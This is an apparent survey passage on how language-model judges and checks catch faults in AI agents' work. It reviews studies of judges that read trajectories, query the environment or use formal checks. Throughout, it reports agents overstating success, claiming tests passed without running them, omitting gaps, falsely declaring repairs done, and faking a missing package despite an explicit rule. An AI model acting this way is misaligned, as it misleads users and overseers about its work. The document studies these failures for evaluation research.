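The judge needed to see the steps to catch faults that leave the reply unchanged. What it was told to assess mattered less, but still had an effect. When the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, it missed 44 of 50 wrong tools and 18 of 50 invented product codes, though it caught all the skipped checks and wrong amounts. No combination of view and instruction did well on invented promises, and the differences are too small to favour any of them.

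A judge can also notice a fault without that having any effect. *Catching One in Five* describes a food-ordering service whose judge wrote notes about faulty carts or order confirmations in 114 of 220 conversations. The judge's form had no category for such faults, so the judge recorded 113 of them under "brand voice". None of the conversations failed the service's final check, which didn't use the judge's scores.

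### The same test on health records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same paired design with more judges and in a different field. The agents looked up test results and placed orders in a simulated health-record system. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one fault each, such as a tenfold dose or the wrong patient. Six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters served as judges. These are their average results when they had to check each step:

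| What the judges saw | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Also the system's responses | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Showing the judge the system's responses helped about as much as showing it the calls. Without the responses, a judge can see that the agent requested a potassium level but not whether it reported the level correctly. Showing the agent's reasoning didn't help overall and made misreported values harder to catch, perhaps because some of it repeated the wrong value.

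Evidence has a similar effect when judges check text. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three judges look for unsupported claims with and without the source material. Access to the source raised balanced accuracy from between 0.57 and 0.59 to between 0.78 and 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the choice of judge affected accuracy far less than access to the source did.

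Two of the faults in Ghafouri's study are false reports. In 60 runs, the program deleted a required order but kept the agent's claim to have placed it. Judges who saw the full trajectory caught 80% of these. In another 60, the agent misreported a value from the patient's record, and the judges caught only 49%. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for verdicts of "safe", and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

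The judges probably did better on the missing orders because the task required those orders, so a judge that checks each required step will notice that one is missing. Nothing in the refund procedure would lead a judge to look for a cancelled subscription. A program that compared claimed orders with submitted ones caught all 60 false claims about orders.

### Faults that agents make themselves

Injected faults show what a judge can detect, but not how often agents make each kind of mistake. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined successful τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 and found at least one violation, such as a forbidden action or a false statement to the customer, in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the model and domain. GPT-5 was the judge, with access to the policy, the task's solution and the full transcript. The researchers checked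 all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed about 94% of them, though this doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

Mohammadi also used Qwen2.5-14B as the agent on 60 refund requests. A program that checks eight rules found faults in 13 runs, all because the agent stopped early. When the same model judged the runs from their full trajectories, it caught only six of the 13 and flagged four of the other 47. It caught 11 when it saw only the reply, but also flagged 18 of the other 47.

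The step-checking judge had caught 44 of 50 injected early stops in the same series of tests. Those runs ended with "I am looking into this and will get back to you", an admission that the work was unfinished. In the seven real runs that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped and wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. This fits Advani's finding that judges recognise failure more easily when the agent admits it. But 13 runs is a very small sample, the agent and the judge were the same model, and the program could not detect wrong tools or invented promises.

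### When faults are rare

Three-quarters of Mohammadi's test runs are faulty, which is far more than most services would tolerate. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty and that the judges keep the same error rates:

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 31 | 314 | 9% |
| Every step, no false alarms | 43 | 0 | 100% |
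| Every step, 3.6% false alarms | 43 | 34 | 55% |

(The shares come from unrounded figures.)

Someone reviewing the reply-only judge's alarms would look at about ten correct runs for every faulty one. The step-checking judge has two rows because seeing no false alarms in 100 correct runs doesn't prove that its false alarm rate is zero. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 3.6%, because at that rate there would still be a 2.5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 correct runs.

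Testing more correct runs would narrow this range. If the judge raised no false alarms in 1,000 correct runs, the lower figure would rise from 55% to about 92%. The calculation also assumes that real faults are as evenly mixed as those in the test. If most real faults were invented promises, the judge would catch far fewer faults.

Ghafouri's strongest judge had a similar problem. Its warnings would be right 63% of the time if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% of the time if 1% were.

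### Setting a limit on false alarms

When a judge returns a score, the developer can reduce false alarms by choosing a stricter cut-off. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to choose one that keeps the false alarm rate below a set limit, where a false alarm means flagging a run that would have succeeded. The method is for judges that estimate an agent's chance of success after every step, so that the developer can stop a failing run early.

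Flagging every run with an estimated chance of success below 1% can wrongly flag far more than 1% of the successful runs, even if the estimates are accurate. Suppose a judge gives 99,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and another 1,000 runs a 50% chance. If these estimates are accurate, 495 runs in the large group succeed and 500 in the small one. The developer flags the whole large group and so rejects 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half.

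E-valuator instead learns from past runs what the scores of successful and failed runs look like:

1. The developer collects a few hundred runs, with the judge's scores and a label for whether each run succeeded.
2. On half of these runs, a simple statistical model learns to estimate the ratio M = p(scores so far | failure) / p(scores so far | success). A high M means that the scores look more like those of a failed run.
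3. In the other half, the method takes the successful runs and records the highest M that each one reached. It sets the alarm level so that only the permitted share of successful runs should ever exceed it, with a safety margin because the sample is small.

The method uses the highest M because having the judge score a run after every step creates many chances for a false alarm.

In one test, Claude Haiku 3.5 judged an agent that answered questions requiring facts from several articles. The researchers set a 40% limit on the share of successful runs flagged by mistake. With the judge's raw scores, they caught 84% of the failed runs but also flagged 60% of the successful ones. With E-valuator, they caught 78% of the failed runs and flagged 31% of the successful ones.

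E-valuator's guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the labelled ones, and it covers false alarms but not missed failures. If a judge scored successful and failed runs the same, E-valuator would still keep false alarms within the limit, but it would flag failed runs no more often than successful ones.

A limit of 40% is also far too high when failures are rare. If 5% of runs fail and a judge catches 80% of them, at least half of its alarms will be right only if it flags no more than about 4% of the successful runs. With a limit of 4% and the researchers' settings, E-valuator never raises an alarm unless there are at least 151 successful runs in the half that sets the alarm level.

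## Work reports by coding agents: checking each claim against the record

Mohammadi's step-checking judge started from the procedure and missed most of the invented promises. A judge can instead start from the report, split it into separate claims and look for evidence for each one. Researchers have checked generated text this way since 2023, when FActScore and FacTool broke texts into small factual claims and compared each with outside evidence. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) applied this method to reports by agents that write software for real developers.

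They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or do not support it. An agent that says all tests pass without running them makes an unfaithful claim, even if the tests would have passed. This measure differs from false success because a report can contain unfaithful claims even when the task succeeded.

### False claims that developers noticed

The reports come from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had already searched 20,574 sessions, including SWE-chat's, for problems a developer had objected to. They found 16,118 such problems, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work.

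Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these examples. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims. For 56 of them, the records did not establish what had really happened, and two authors sorted the other 339 into categories:

| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating task success | 235 | 69.3% | Reported "Done" after sending the work to the wrong place |
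| Misreporting observations | 45 | 13.3% | Reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | Blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it |
| Misattributing evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Used an old version's health check as evidence about a new one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories.

Requiring both an objection and an admission makes the cases more reliable but probably distorts the shares. Developers notice a feature that still doesn't work more easily than a wrong explanation of why it works, so the true share of overstated success may be lower than 69.3%.

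Most of the overstated successes involved some real work. In 110 claims, the agent reported complete work when a required part was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle. In another 56, it treated an intermediate result as proof of something further. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

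### Two reports with real evidence behind them

In case r6748, an agent had to update a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project). The pull request was linked to a branch (a separate line of work) in the contributor's fork, their personal copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done".

The agent had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request was unchanged. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which had no effect, then found the mistake and uploaded the work to the contributor's fork. This time it also checked that the pull request contained the new version and was ready to merge.

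The merge, the tests and the upload all took place. A judge that checked only whether the tests had passed and the upload had succeeded would have confirmed both and missed the error. To catch it, the judge had to compare the upload's destination with the branch that the pull request used.

In case r4587, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that production, the live version of the service, was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but it listed an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

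Here the result that seemed to support the claim also contained the evidence against it. A state check that tested only whether the service was healthy would have passed, even though users were still running the code without the fix.

### How common unfaithful claims are, and what they cost

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often reports are wrong, because the researchers selected them for being wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore drew 500 other sessions at random and took one report from each where possible, which gave them 435 work reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the record of the work before it, and another checked the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

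This estimate does not depend on whether a user noticed anything. It counts only claims that could be checked against the record, so the true share may be higher. It also gives a trivial miscount the same weight as a false claim about a live service. The developers in SWE-chat worked on public projects and had agreed to share their logs, so the figure may not apply to company software.

In 286 of the cases that users had challenged, handling the problem took an average of 4.29 user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times include only the agent's responses and tool calls, not the time users spent reading, testing or waiting to reply.

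Some of this was work the agent should have done anyway, such as uploading the changes to the right fork, so the false report did not cause all of it. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, but broken software would have annoyed them even if the agent had reported it honestly.

### A judge that checks one claim at a time

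Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, a language-model judge based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It works in three steps:

1. It reads the whole report and the record of the work that led up to it. It does not see what happened afterwards, so a user's objection cannot give away the answer.
2. It picks out the claims that it can check and compares each with the record. The four categories guide this comparison. For a claim of success, for instance, it looks at what the task required and which conditions the agent had tested.
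3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, quotes the claim and the evidence, and gives a reason.

For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and records and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly chosen reports, counting an unfaithful claim as a positive.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
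|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| F1, unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1, faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, so the rarer kind counts as much as the more common one. A judge that never flagged a claim as unfaithful would be right about 79% of these claims, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%.

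The percentages imply that about 484 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught about 421 of them and raised 42 false alarms, while the simple question caught 289 and raised 78.

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but the simple question revealed nothing clearly wrong in the agent's summary.

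In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the file had not existed before and the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded.

FaithDetector's results are the strongest evidence so far that language models can judge agents' reports. Its verdicts have an AUROC of about 0.92, whereas Advani's judges, which gave one overall verdict on each run, never scored above 0.65.

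Splitting the report into claims cannot explain the whole difference, because the simple question also scores about 0.78. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than Advani's judges. Its job may also have been easier, because FaithDetector only had to decide whether the record supported what the agent had written, while Advani's judges had to decide whether the agent's task had succeeded.

### How far the result holds

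The test left out claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the record. In use, FaithDetector would have to label these claims faithful or unfaithful too, and nobody has measured how well it does so. They made up 14% of the claims that agents had admitted were wrong (56 of 395).

It would help if a judge could give a third answer besides true and false. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the final outcome "unverified" if the only support comes from the recorded run and not from the finished work.

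The researchers also made the labels themselves, and the detector used categories they had developed. When GPT-6 Astra got only the simple question, it wasn't told what they meant by "unfaithful". The detector's 12.64-point advantage in macro-F1 may therefore come partly from being given the researchers' standard. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector, and that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the categories. A better test would use labels from an independent team.

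The unfaithful claims were also concentrated in a few reports. Reports with one or two such claims account for at most 148 of the 484, so at least 336 came from the 57 reports with three or more. The recall of 86.98% therefore mostly reflects these reports, and it may be different for a report with a single unfaithful claim among several faithful ones.

Precision would also be lower where unfaithful claims are rarer. If 5% of claims were unfaithful instead of about 20%, the same error rates would reduce precision from 91% to 67%.

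Self-preference probably doesn't explain the good result. Tang and colleagues report that Claude models wrote 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses for which the model is recorded, so a judge from OpenAI was mostly assessing another company's models.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from the same collection of sessions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether anything in an agent's log supported each claim that simple rules could not match to the log. These were probably the harder claims.

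A person checked 99 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 56% of them (kappa 0.185). The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person found unsupported. In one session from this sample, an agent reported "All tests pass" though it had only searched the test files and never run them.

Splitting a report into claims is therefore not enough if the judge gives the agent credit too easily. The two experiments differ in the model, the instructions and the choice of claims, so they do not show which of these matters most.

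FaithDetector also needs a detailed record. In case r4587, catching the error depended on knowing which version of the code the healthy result referred to. If the log had contained only the word "healthy", even a careful judge could not have caught it.

### Reports that mislead without a false claim

A claim check starts with what the agent wrote, so it cannot catch what the agent left out. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, show how much this can matter. They asked 12 models to review collections of 100 or more files, and a program recorded which files each agent opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened.

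Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% falsely claimed to be complete and 19.6% admitted the gap. The other 27.5% made no false claim about coverage but did not mention the gap either. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so these are not typical rates. Two of the models misled their users in quite different ways:

| | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed to be complete | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
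|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 (59%) | 0 | 25 (41%) |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 (10%) | 54 (66%) | 20 (24%) |

A user would learn about the missing files from 41% of Opus's incomplete reviews but only 24% of Grok's. A judge that checked only claims would still rate Grok as much more honest than Opus.

Training agents on such a judge's verdicts could make this worse, because an agent can avoid false claims by claiming less. Yang and colleagues suggest testing an evaluation with an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report of the same work. A good reporting score should differ across the three, while the task score should stay the same.

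### Measuring what reports leave out

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), measures omissions more broadly, with a method called CtxGap. Agents worked on 37 problems in open-source Python projects. They investigated, wrote a fix, tested it and assessed the remaining risks, reporting after each stage.

At each of these points, a language model picked facts out of the full record, such as a failed attempt or a remaining risk, and wrote a question and reference answer for each. The same model then answered every question twice, once from the agent's reports alone and once from the full record. A judge gave each answer full, half or no credit. Because the model and the questions were the same both times, the difference in scores shows how much information the reports lacked.

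In one task, an agent working on Django, a web framework, found a risk in its fix. With certain custom user accounts, someone who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. The model explained this risk correctly in all three attempts when it had the full record, but never when it had only the reports. The reports did not describe the condition, so a claim check would have had no claim about it to compare with the record.

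These are the average scores on 4,799 questions:

| What the model read | Average length (characters) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

Out of 100 questions about the work, a reader would get about 93 right with the full record but only 52 with the reports, a gap of 40.7 percentage points. The reports were about 4% as long as the record, so they had to leave out most of it. The questions also came from the record, which gave it an advantage. The gap is therefore not the share of reports that are misleading, or the share of important information that agents hide.

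It is harder to tell whether the missing facts mattered, because no human supervisors judged their relevance. Instead, two language models independently labelled a sample of the questions by whether the answer would help a supervisor. The gap was still 36.1 points on the questions that both labelled as relevant.

The gap was also 34.8 points at the end of the 30 tasks in which the agent had fixed the problem, so it was not limited to failed work. The agents scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them the same questions directly. They could supply most of the missing information, but a supervisor would have to know what to ask.

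When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, the score rose by about eight points, so length does not explain the whole gap.

The reports often mentioned a fact but gave too little detail. For example, one report referred to a test with a fake database program but did not explain that the agent had written two scripts or what each one did. Two people examined 195 of the facts that readers of the reports had missed. One estimated that such partial mentions accounted for 55% of the gap and facts the reports never mentioned for 42%. The other estimated 59% and 34%.

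The 37 tasks were not a random sample, and one model, HY4-preview, did most of the writing, answering and marking of the questions. In a repeat with a DeepSeek model in all these roles, the gap was similar, at 39.8 points.

### Judges that look for omissions

To find an omission, a judge has to check whether each important fact in the record appears in the report. Language models do this badly without help. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with parts removed, and they often failed to identify what was missing.

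Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in judges of medical notes. They paired accurate notes of consultations with copies that each contained one error, and gave the judges the consultation transcripts. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the faulty note below the accurate one in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

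Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several verdicts did not solve this. Results clearly improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

An agent's report may be harder to check than a medical note, because most of the record does not belong in the report. The judge has to decide which omissions matter, and models may disagree. When two models graded the importance of medical details without instructions, their kappa was only 0.177. With a written guide, another pair of models reached a kappa of 0.662 on a larger set of details.

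The judge's task is much easier when the developer knows in advance what a report must disclose. In the file reviews, the program had already listed the unopened files, so the judge only had to check whether the agent had disclosed that it didn't open them.

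## Judges that inspect the environment themselves

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes an agent that emails a slide deck to a company mailing group at a user's request. The trajectory looks like a routine internal email, but the group includes an outside address that is visible only in the mail system's records. A judge that read the trajectory found no harm, while a judge that could query the final state found the address. The paper gives another reason not to rely on the trajectory alone, since the agent being judged wrote part of it.

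The most common proposal is therefore to let the judge look at the files, databases or pages itself. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) named this approach in *Agent-as-a-Judge* and tested it on three coding agents, using 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Their judge agreed with the consensus of three experts about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for an ordinary language-model judge, and cost about 98% less than the experts. Pairs of experts disagreed on 10% to 30% of the requirements before they discussed them. The agents failed most requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts more than half the time. The term has since broadened. A 2026 survey, also called *Agent-as-a-Judge*, applies it to any judge that bases its verdict on explicit checks, even one that only discusses the case with another judge and never looks at the environment.

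### AJ-Bench: the same judge with and without tools

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested this on a wider range of work. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks in three domains:

- **Web research** (183 runs): finding facts online, where the judge can use a browser.
- **Data systems** (229 runs): changing files or database records, which the judge can read.
- **Office software** (104 runs): editing slides, documents and spreadsheets, which the judge can open and click on.

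For the last two domains, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, and the judge examined this copy. They left out tasks whose final state they could not reproduce reliably.

One task was to move an image to the right side of slide 2. The judge looked at the end of the recording, where a text outline of the screen showed the image at horizontal position 930, and clicked on the image in the live copy to confirm this. It then went back to the first step, where the image had been at 364, and to the step in which the agent dragged it. The status bar read "Slide 2 of 2", so this was the correct slide. The judge calculated that the middle of the slide was at about 834, and passed the run because the image was to the right of that.

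The main measure was F1, with successful runs as the positives. Because of the cost, Shi and colleagues gave tools to only two models in the main test:

| Judge | F1, trajectory only | F1, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | not tested |

Tools improved both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Pro by about 13 points. A stronger model can partly make up for lacking tools, since Gemini 3 Pro without them did better than GPT-5-mini with them. In a smaller test of four other models on three kinds of task, tools improved 11 of 12 results. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8% to 62.7%.

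Without tools, the judges often scored no better than a judge that passed every run. The published error rates imply that such a judge would have an F1 of 62% to 67% on each of the five kinds of data and office task. GPT-5-mini beat this baseline on only one of the five and DeepSeek on three. With tools, both beat it on all five.

### Where judges with tools still fail

F1 also hides which errors the tools removed. These are DeepSeek's error rates:

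| Task | Failures accepted, trajectory only | Failures accepted, with tools | Successes rejected, trajectory only | Successes rejected, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Slides | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Documents | 39% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |
| Web research, broad | 44% | 41% | 30% | 17% |
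| Web research, in depth | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |

DeepSeek improved mainly because it rejected fewer successful runs. On file tasks it accepted about half of the failed runs with or without tools, and on in-depth web research it accepted more failed runs with tools than without. This matters because a judge of agents' reports is meant to catch failures. GPT-5-mini accepted fewer failed runs with tools on six of the seven kinds of task, but it still accepted 38% of them on file tasks and 35% on database tasks. The office groups have only 24 to 42 runs each, so their rates are imprecise.

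Lack of access explains few of the remaining errors. On file tasks, Shi and colleagues attribute about 56% of DeepSeek's errors to misreading what a tool returned, 37% to reasoning wrongly from correct evidence, and only about 7% to not using a tool or using the wrong one.

In one task, an agent had to fix a bug in an object-recognition program. The bug was a wrong number in one layer of the network, but the agent changed an unrelated line. The judge had full access to the evidence but hadn't identified what to look for. It opened the file, read hundreds of lines and analysed the agent's change at length, but never checked the layer with the bug.

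Another task was to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a separate folder. The benchmark's rule required every copy to be moved, but the agent left one copy of each in place. The judge compared all the files, found the remaining copies and considered both readings of the instruction, then accepted the agent's reading as "defensible". The fault is arguably in the instruction, and some people would side with the judge.

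Allowing the judge more rounds of tool use raised its scores, particularly when it had few to begin with. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 72.4% at the low setting to 76.0% at medium, then fell to 73.8% at high.

Tools can also help a judge search a long recording without giving it any new evidence. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on long desktop recordings, one of which has 195 steps. In one example, the agent draws a shape that doesn't match the request, then recolours and exports it as asked, so the run looks successful unless the judge finds the step where the shape was drawn.

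### FormalJudge: leaving the conclusion to a program

If judges often have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion, one solution is to have a program draw it. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model splits the user's request into small questions about the run.
2. A program reads structured values, such as prices, directly from the log. The model answers the remaining questions.
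3. The system writes the user's requirements as logical rules in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs.
4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, determines whether the facts satisfy all the rules.

Suppose a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that if they fly, the hotel stay must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March.

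| Rule | With the facts from the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost ≤ budget | $750 ≤ $800 | Holds |
| If flying, check-in date ≥ arrival date | 15 March ≥ 16 March | Fails |

The run fails because one rule fails. A model reading the whole log might have overlooked the one-day difference.

The method can give a wrong verdict when the rule doesn't match the user's request. In the example, the user wanted the hotel to start on the arrival day, but the rule also allows later days. Z3 would wrongly pass a hotel booked from 20 March, even though it applied the rule correctly.

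Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on runs by seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model. These are the average accuracies over the seven:

| What the judge had to detect | Plain judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Broken user requirements | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Fabricated results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

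The paper reports an average gain of 16.6% over the plain judge, although the figures in its main table average 17.7 percentage points. The gain was largest for fabricated results, where an agent invents an outcome when it cannot do the task. This may be because the final check uses only facts from the agent's actions and the tools' output, and ignores the agent's explanations.

The formal proof's contribution is less clear. Zhou and colleagues argue that a Python script checks only specific cases while a proof covers all of them, but a judge of one finished run has only one case to check. An ordinary program can also determine that 750 is less than 800. Splitting the request into small questions may account for much of the gain.

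The way correct verdicts were determined is another weakness. Three language models each judged every run three times, and the majority verdict counted as correct. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.5, which also served as the judge. The accuracies therefore measure how often the judge agreed with language models that read the same logs, not whether its verdicts matched the state of any database.

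A model still has to turn the request into requirements and extract facts that a program can't read directly. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to these two steps. FormalJudge also takes its facts from the log, so it would miss the outside address in the mailing group unless a tool call had listed the members.

### A repair that lasts less than a second

Checking the environment once may not be enough if its state changes. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents had to repair faults in running applications, such as a chat service that had stopped delivering messages. No language model judges the result. After the agent finishes, one set of checks sends the application normal traffic for three minutes and measures speed and errors. Another restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and confirms that the agent changed only what it was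 allowed to change. For every task, the researchers verified that a known correct repair passes these checks and that doing nothing fails them.

The researchers also tested whether the checks would detect a false report. In a modified task, a process that the agent could not reach reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent had to state whether it had resolved the fault. The researchers set the diagnosis check to accept any report of "resolved", so only the outcome checks could detect a false one.

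The agent reported the fault resolved in 11 of 17 runs, but all 11 failed the outcome checks. In the other six, it correctly reported that the fault remained. In 17 runs of the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and said so every time.

The 11 agents had some evidence for their claims, since each had successfully written to the database in the short interval before the fault returned. None had seen the fault persist, so Fu and colleagues describe the reports as overconfident. They present the result as evidence about their checks, not about agents in general, because it comes from one agent configuration and an artificial task.

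A judge with access to the database could make the same mistake by trying one write at the wrong moment. Checking for long enough exposed the false reports. The problem also occurs outside the artificial task. The main experiment of 3,000 runs had 782 failures in which the agent's change was in place when it declared the work finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger.

### When the final state is right

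State checks can reject real successes, as the WebArena rules did, but they can also pass runs that went badly. Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it passes the state check but breaks at least one of six conditions. As described earlier, they found this in 27% to 78% of successful τ-bench runs. Four of the conditions concern procedure and honesty:

- The agent followed the policy.
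- It described the policy correctly.
- It did what it said it did.
- It reported data correctly.

The other two are about whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Corrupt successes therefore include some runs in which the agent followed the procedure but served the customer poorly.

Requiring all six conditions changed the ranking of agents. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a success rate of 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%. When only runs that met every condition counted, Kimi led 27% to 16%.

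Some of these runs contained false reports even though the final state was right. In GPT-5's airline runs, 19% of the violations were mismatches between what the agent said it did and what it did. In a recurring pattern, the agent agreed to do something once the customer had confirmed, but never made the tool call. A state check catches Advani's false successes by definition, but it would miss every false report in a corrupt success.

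The final state can also lose evidence. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents an ordinary data task in a workspace that contained untrusted code. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files. The code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 49 of those 62 the agent did not mention the security problem. Agents denied in three reports that the code had run, including one from a trial where the monitor had recorded 19 runs.

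Inspecting the files afterwards would not have been a reliable substitute for the monitor. In 10 of the 62 trials, the agent had deleted or overwritten the trace the code left. In another trial, the code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report where the trace would have been, so a simple check wrongly counted the code as having run. Most of the omissions may not have been concealment, because in 52 of the 62 trials the agent had not explicitly recognised the problem by the time the code first ran.

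### Tasks that cannot be done

A tester can do without a judge by setting a task that has no honest solution. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software projects so that the projects' tests would pass. Each project needed a package that the agent could not obtain, for example because it was on a private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake replacement or changed the tests. A passing test therefore proved that the agent had cheated, and that any claim to have set up the project properly was false.

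Matter used two existing systems, Repo2Run and SetupX. In the main SetupX experiment, agents faked the package in all 16 runs when no rule forbade it. When the prompt explicitly forbade it, they still did so in 15 of 24 runs. One agent quoted the prompt's rule, acknowledged that it should report failure, and then decided that writing the package was "providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

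Both systems marked most of these runs as successful. This is unsurprising for Repo2Run, because its main check is only whether the tests can be found, not whether they pass. The SetupX result is more serious because its judges already inspect the environment. One language model examines the software and runs the tests during setup. Afterwards, a second checks for problems, including in the agent's actions, and a third investigates what the second found. Access to the environment did not reliably expose the fakes, perhaps because the judges were mainly checking for a working setup.

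An impossible task should be paired with a solvable one, because on the impossible task alone, an agent that always gives up would look honest. In later experiments, Matter included a project that the agents could set up, and they set it up in every graded run. The same experiments showed that agents will report failure if they have a clear way to do it. Two models cheated in none of their 16 runs each in a simple system that Matter had built, where they had a direct rule against replacements, a tool for reporting problems and an automatic stop after a report.

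Matter graded the tests and not the agents' messages, so the counts show how often agents faked a package, not how often they hid it. An agent could write a replacement and openly say so. There were also only a few impossible projects, and they show how agents behave when they cannot succeed honestly, which may be rare in ordinary work. The method also requires tasks that look real, and Matter revised two of the projects after an agent remarked that the repository seemed to be a test.

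### What each kind of evidence can establish

Suppose again that an agent reports refunding $60 for a broken lamp. A judge could have any of four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reply | What the agent claimed, and whether it admitted a problem | Whether the refund exists |
| The trajectory | Whether the agent requested the refund, what the payment system returned, and which steps came first | What happened outside the recorded calls, or after they ended |
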